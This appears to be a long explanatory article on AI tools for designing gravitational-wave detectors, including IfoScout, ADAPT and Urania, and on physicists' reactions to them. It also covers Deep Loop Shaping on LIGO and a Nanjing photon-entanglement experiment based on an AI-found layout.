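These simulated detectors outperform Advanced LIGO mainly because they are longer. If the mirrors' apparent motion stays the same, an arm five times as long makes the detector five times as sensitive to strain. The longest detector has arms 5.5 times as long as LIGO's and a range 5.9 times as large. In the six proposed detectors, the range grows only 8 to 23 per cent more than the length does. Wider beams, which reduce coating noise, probably account for part of this extra range.

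The reinforcement learning is more useful for showing what each extra kilometre of arm length would require. In the second network, for example, site 2 has 8 km arms without any tunnels. Making them 9.5 km long would increase the range by 18 per cent but need 8.5 km of tunnels.

Lanchares and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. Their model leaves out the curvature of the Earth, which matters for the longest detector because a straight 22 km arm that starts out level ends about 38 m above the curved surface. The model adds a tunnel or a support wherever the ground is more than 5 m above or below the arm, so including curvature could change the construction estimates considerably. The two sites are also only about 400 km apart, while the team cites about 2,500 km as a better separation.

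IfoScout could in principle be used with a program like Urania, with Urania used to design the optics and IfoScout to select the site. IfoScout's own optical stage currently adjusts only mirror curvature and arm length, so it cannot find a new topology.

### ADAPT: language models that improve the search

ADAPT, the newest of the five tools, uses language models to write the search program. Feng and colleagues published it in October 2026. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 propose rules for choosing a starting design and for improving it. ADAPT runs each proposal on a differentiable detector simulator and returns the results to the models, which revise the code. The simulator appears to be Differometor, because the grid and several names in the software match those of Differometor.

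The language models do this work in advance, so they did not directly design the detectors in the final test. Before that test, the team froze the best rules, then applied them to eight layouts of the 3×3 grid that had not been used in development.

For each new layout, ADAPT searches a library of 15,409 earlier designs for the 64 most similar ones. It measures the distance between two layouts as

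d = (mismatches at the nine centres)/9 + (mismatches at the twelve edge positions)/12

A part of a different type counts as one mismatch. At the centres, a part of the same type with a different orientation counts as a quarter of a mismatch. If two layouts differ in the type of one centre, the orientation of another and two edge parts, the distance between them is therefore 1.25/9 + 2/12, or about 0.31. ADAPT copies the settings that the two layouts share and fills in the rest with typical values from the library.

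It then simulates each of the 64 candidates once and normally keeps the four best, plus four others that differ as much as possible from those already chosen. It optimises these eight for three minutes each, and the best two for another 18 minutes. Meanwhile, a separate search that does not start from the library runs for an hour, to guard against relying too heavily on old designs. But the published procedure chooses the final starting point from the two library designs, so it is unclear how much the separate search contributes.

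The rules for improving the design turned out to be a modest revision of Adam, a standard optimiser that SPROUT also uses. Adam follows a running average of recent gradients and gives each setting its own step size. ADAPT's version forgets old gradients sooner. The average age of the gradients it follows is about two steps instead of nine. It also multiplies each step by

s = 0.05 + 0.95r²

where r is the share of the time that remains. Steps start at full size, fall to 29 per cent of it halfway through and end at 5 per cent, so the search explores boldly at first and makes only small corrections near the deadline. If a calculation produces an invalid number, the program discards that step.

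On the eight test layouts, ADAPT reached a mean loss of 0.204. The best classical optimiser, a version of Adam that adds random noise, reached 0.452, and GEPA, the best rival system in which language models revise programs, reached 0.540. All the methods had the same total running time, including the time ADAPT spent choosing where to start.

Feng and colleagues report these differences as reductions in loss of 54.9 and 62.2 per cent. The loss is the logarithm of the noise relative to a reference detector, so the noise itself falls by less. ADAPT's designs have about 1.6 times the reference detector's noise, compared with 2.8 times for the classical optimiser and 3.5 times for GEPA. ADAPT's noise is 44 per cent lower than the classical optimiser's.

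All eight of ADAPT's losses are above zero, so none of its designs beats the reference detector, which is probably Voyager, as in the Differometor benchmark. The best design has about 1.2 times the reference detector's noise, and the worst has about 2.6 times. Some of the eight layouts may be unable to do better, since ADAPT has to work with the topology it is given. It can switch off parts that contribute almost nothing, as it did with three branches of one layout, but it does not choose new parts.

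To find out which parts of ADAPT matter, the team removed them one at a time:

| Version | Mean loss | Noise relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Adam, without ADAPT's starting point | 0.776 | 6.0 |
| One library design, improved with GEPA | 0.423 | 2.6 |
| Full system without scientific guidance in the prompts | 0.303 | 2.0 |
| ADAPT's starting point, improved with ordinary Adam | 0.256 | 1.8 |
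| Full ADAPT | 0.204 | 1.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from ADAPT's starting point. Running ordinary Adam from that point cuts the noise by about 70 per cent, and replacing Adam with the revised optimiser cuts the remaining noise by only 11 per cent. On one of the eight layouts, the revised optimiser made the result worse, with the full system reaching 0.408 against 0.371 for ordinary Adam from the same starting point. On another, a single library design improved with GEPA reached 0.138 against the full system's 0.139, effectively a tie.

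The comparison with the classical optimisers therefore mostly measures how much a library of earlier designs helps a search. The test's time limit excludes the computing time needed to build the library and run the language models. Feng and colleagues consider this extra computation worthwhile when simulations are slow to run, but they expect less benefit for layouts that differ greatly from those in the library. A search for unfamiliar topologies, like Urania's, would involve such layouts.

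## What physicists have said about the designs

Most published opinions about Urania's designs come from the people who produced them. Adhikari, a co-author, led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s. He told Quanta Magazine that the program's first outputs looked like "alien things" that people could not comprehend. Even after the team learned to clean up the designs, he said, he would have called one of them "ridiculous" if a student had brought it to him. The researchers then needed months to work out what it did.

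His change of mind carries some weight because few people know LIGO's optics better. But he is judging his own project, and he based his conclusion on simulations.

Krenn, the first author, said in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light that machines can now find "super-human solutions in science". He was more careful about the detectors, saying only that they "seem to be better" than human blueprints. "Super-human" fairly describes the search, since nobody could tune 187 settings by hand, but it fits the ideas less well. In their 2024 workshop abstract, Krenn and colleagues reported "entirely new physics ideas" at the core of the best designs, but in the preprint they connect the designs to known effects and write of "new ideas or generalizations". The preprint's wording is more accurate, because physicists had already described variational readout, optical springs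 and a close relative of the side-pumped layout.

When Physical Review X accepted the paper in February 2025, Krenn's Artificial Scientist Lab said it was pleased partly because the detector work showed that methods the group had spent ten years developing for quantum experiments could be used much more widely in physics. This claim about the method is easier to defend than claims about the detectors, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone can build them.

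### Views from outside the team

Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum-optics expert at the University of Toronto, seems to be the only physicist outside the team who has been widely quoted on the work. He told Quanta Magazine that thousands of people had thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years, so anything new from the AI is "something thousands of people failed to do".

Steinberg's high praise is conditional. He was talking about what a new idea would mean, and the article doesn't report that he had checked whether the designs were new or would work. Physicists had also already thought of some of what Urania used. Kimble and colleagues had analysed variational readout for LIGO more than 20 years before the preprint, so for that part of the broadband design, "had not built" would be more accurate than "failed to do". Steinberg's point applies better to the particular combinations, such as the lightweight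 mirrors in the supernova design's external ring. He also agreed that AI has yet to invent new concepts in physics.

At least one other specialist has studied the work closely. Krenn and colleagues thank Haixing Miao for reviewing their manuscript. Miao was well placed to judge it because he co-wrote the 2023 proposal for an L-shaped cavity, the closest precedent for Urania's transducer. However, he has also written papers on detector design with Adhikari, and the team credits his comments only with improving the presentation. The team also thanks two working groups, one on quantum noise and one on advanced interferometer configurations, for their support, but none of these acknowledgements is a public endorsement.

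No detector builder outside the team appears to have published a detailed assessment of the designs. The closest is Shoemaker's mention of AI among the ideas for later Cosmic Explorer detectors, which suggests interest in the approach but does not assess any of Urania's layouts. The lack of published criticism is not evidence of agreement, since nobody has yet proposed funding one of these designs.

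### Whether anyone understands the designs

The German science magazine Spektrum ran an article under a headline that translates as "AI delivers solutions that humans don't understand". Its summary goes further, stating that nobody understands why the AI's detector design works. The Debrief's *“Scientists Don’t Yet Fully Understand” These Intriguing New Gravitational Wave Detectors* makes a milder claim, attributed to Krenn's lab, that scientists don't yet fully understand some of the strategies. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light is partly responsible for the stronger claim, because its statement described many of the tricks and techniques as "still completely alien" to the researchers.

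Krenn and colleagues explained the broadband design in terms of variational readout and a weak optical spring, and supported the explanation with further simulations. Spektrum's claim is therefore wrong about this design.

Their explanation of the supernova design is good but less complete. They have shown that light pressure amplifies the signal, but not how much each mirror contributes. The neutron-star design is the least well understood of the three. They have not explained why moving one of the lasers helps, and they analysed only the simplified version of the design.

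The team examined several other designs and found that most share the side-pumped transducer, so those are partly understood. But the preprint explains only three layouts in detail, and the Detector Zoo contains about 50. Adhikari's research group also explains two of the three differently on its website (see the sections on those designs). The Debrief's wording is therefore close to the truth. Physicists understand some of the designs well and others partly, and they have published no explanation for most of the collection.

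In one sense, physicists understand all of the designs, because each consists of familiar parts that obey known equations, and Finesse can calculate the light at any point. But they lack a short explanation of why the parts work so well together, which would let them predict the effect of changing one or use the same trick elsewhere.

Krenn has more recently tried to make such accounts easier to find. In February 2026, the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* reported on a project in which language models write readable computer code for designing experiments. A physicist can read the code to find the general rule behind a family of layouts. The project covered quantum optics, so it does not explain any of the detectors.

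### The Physics World debate

Malone (2026) asked physicists what should happen when AI produces results that people cannot follow, in *AI's black box problem*, a July feature in Physics World. The feature does not discuss the detector designs. Its main examples come from particle physics, where neural networks sort and compress collision data and researchers may not know how a network reached its conclusion.

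David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that reproducibility matters more to him than interpretability. Urania's designs do well by that standard because their settings are public, and anyone with Finesse can recalculate a sensitivity curve without knowing how Urania found the design. An unexplained design is easier to check than an unexplained data analysis, because physicists can examine the design's physics separately from the program that produced it.

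Repeating the calculation catches only some kinds of error, because a second run of Finesse leaves out the same physics as the first. Differometor is not a fully independent check either, since it is based on Finesse.

Admir Greljo, a particle theorist at the University of Basel, told Malone that people could verify the work of even a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Testing predictions about a detector means building hardware.

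Sutherland's preference for reproducibility is also harder to apply once construction starts. A working detector always has noise that its designers did not expect, and its operators have to trace that noise to a mirror, a beam or a control loop. This would be very difficult if nobody knew what each part of the layout was for. Operators therefore need to understand the design, even if that understanding isn't needed to trust the sensitivity curve.

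### Whether AI has already improved LIGO

No observatory has changed its layout because of Urania, but some popular accounts treat the designs as an upgrade that has already happened. The Digital Speaker's *AI Designed a Physics Experiment So Bizarre, Thousands of Scientists Missed It*, an article by a technology speaker, says that LIGO cost $1.1 billion and that "an AI just made it 15% better". The 15% figure comes from Adhikari's remark to Quanta Magazine about how much better LIGO would have been if the program's ideas had been available during its construction.

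A different AI project, Deep Loop Shaping, has run on LIGO, which may add to the confusion, especially as Adhikari is a co-author of both. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Caltech and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy developed it to keep LIGO's mirrors still. LIGO's existing control system senses unwanted mirror motion and pushes back, but the sensors have noise of their own, so the system also pushes when it shouldn't. Christopher Wipf, a Caltech scientist who worked on the project, compares this to the faint hiss of noise-cancelling headphones in a quiet room.

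The team used reinforcement learning to train a new controller on dozens of simulated LIGOs, rewarding it for reducing noise and penalizing it for adding noise. In 2024, the team tested the controller on the real detector in Livingston. According to LIGO (2025), which calls the method a proof of concept, noise from the control system fell by a factor of 30 to 100 between 10 and 30 Hz.

These factors describe only one source of noise. If the control system caused half of the total noise power at some frequency, removing all of its noise would make the detector 1.4 times as sensitive there. If it caused 90 per cent, the detector would become 3.2 times as sensitive.

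The test also lasted only an hour. In the abstract of an April 2026 talk, *Improving mirror stabilization control of a gravitational wave observatory*, the speaker still describes the control system in operation as a source of harmful noise, so the AI controller was probably not in regular use by then.

Caltech Experimental Gravity's *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO* distinguishes Deep Loop Shaping, which finds a better controller for a fixed layout, from Urania, which looks for a better layout. The group would like to combine the two to design a layout and its controller together, but describes this as an open research problem. Combining them would be especially useful for Urania's designs, because nobody has yet shown that a control system could keep them running.

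### The entanglement experiment in Nanjing

Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, refers to both the detectors and a much smaller experiment. Only the smaller experiment has been shown to work in a laboratory.

Krenn's group used PyTheus, a program that represents quantum-optics experiments as networks of points and lines, to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, so that measurements on them would be more strongly correlated than classical physics allows. Physicists had known one method, entanglement swapping, since 1993. They start with two entangled pairs and jointly measure one photon from each, which leaves the other two entangled. PyTheus produced a layout that looked nothing like this. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. His group then analysed the layout mathematically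 and found that it should work.

Wang, Hou and colleagues built the layout at Nanjing University and described the work in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024). Krenn is a co-author, so the test was not fully independent, but the Nanjing team had to make the layout work with real equipment.

The scheme has four sources, each of which occasionally emits a pair of photons, and four paths for the photons. The paths overlap so that one photon arrives at the end of each path only if sources 1 and 2 both fire or sources 3 and 4 both fire. The photons on the two outer paths are both vertically polarised if sources 1 and 2 fired, and both horizontally polarised if sources 3 and 4 fired. If nothing in the apparatus reveals which sources fired, the two possibilities form a superposition in which the outer photons are entangled. The photons on the inner paths only signal that the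 process has succeeded.

The team sent laser pulses through one crystal twice. It had to adjust four mirrors so that photons from both passes arrived at the same time, because a difference in timing would reveal which pass a photon came from.

The results were:

| Measurement | Entanglement shown if above | Ideal value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell value S | 2 | 2.83 | 2.27 ± 0.08 |
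| Fidelity, both inner photons detected | 0.5 | 1 | 0.868 ± 0.007 |
| Fidelity, one inner photon detected | 0.5 | close to 1 | 0.614 ± 0.011 |

The Bell value combines four measurements of how strongly the photons' polarisations are correlated. Fidelity is how closely the measured state matches the intended one. The last row is for a version that leaves one of the inner photons undetected, which standard entanglement swapping cannot do. The team made this possible by weakening two of the sources, which suppresses an unwanted combination of emissions.

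That version is a particularly clear example of a laboratory test revealing what a calculation missed. By Wang and colleagues' formula for the state, the unwanted combination should have reduced the fidelity by only a few per cent. The measured fidelity was almost 39 per cent below the ideal, so most of the loss must have come from effects that the formula leaves out, possibly including extra photon pairs and small differences between photons that were meant to be identical. The calculation correctly predicted that the photons would be entangled but greatly overestimated the quality of the entanglement.

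The equivalent of that second question matters most for the detectors. A detector has to beat a competitor by a measurable amount, whereas an entangled state can be far from perfect and still serve as a demonstration. Urania's best supernova design is on average 1.6 times as sensitive as the optimised baseline. If effects missing from the simulation raised its noise by the same factor and left the baseline's unchanged, the design would have no advantage.

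A tabletop version of the side-pumped layout could answer some of the open questions, such as how well two lasers can stay in phase and how the layout responds when its mirrors drift. But it could not confirm the predicted sensitivity, which depends on kilometre-long arms, heavy mirrors and megawatts of light.
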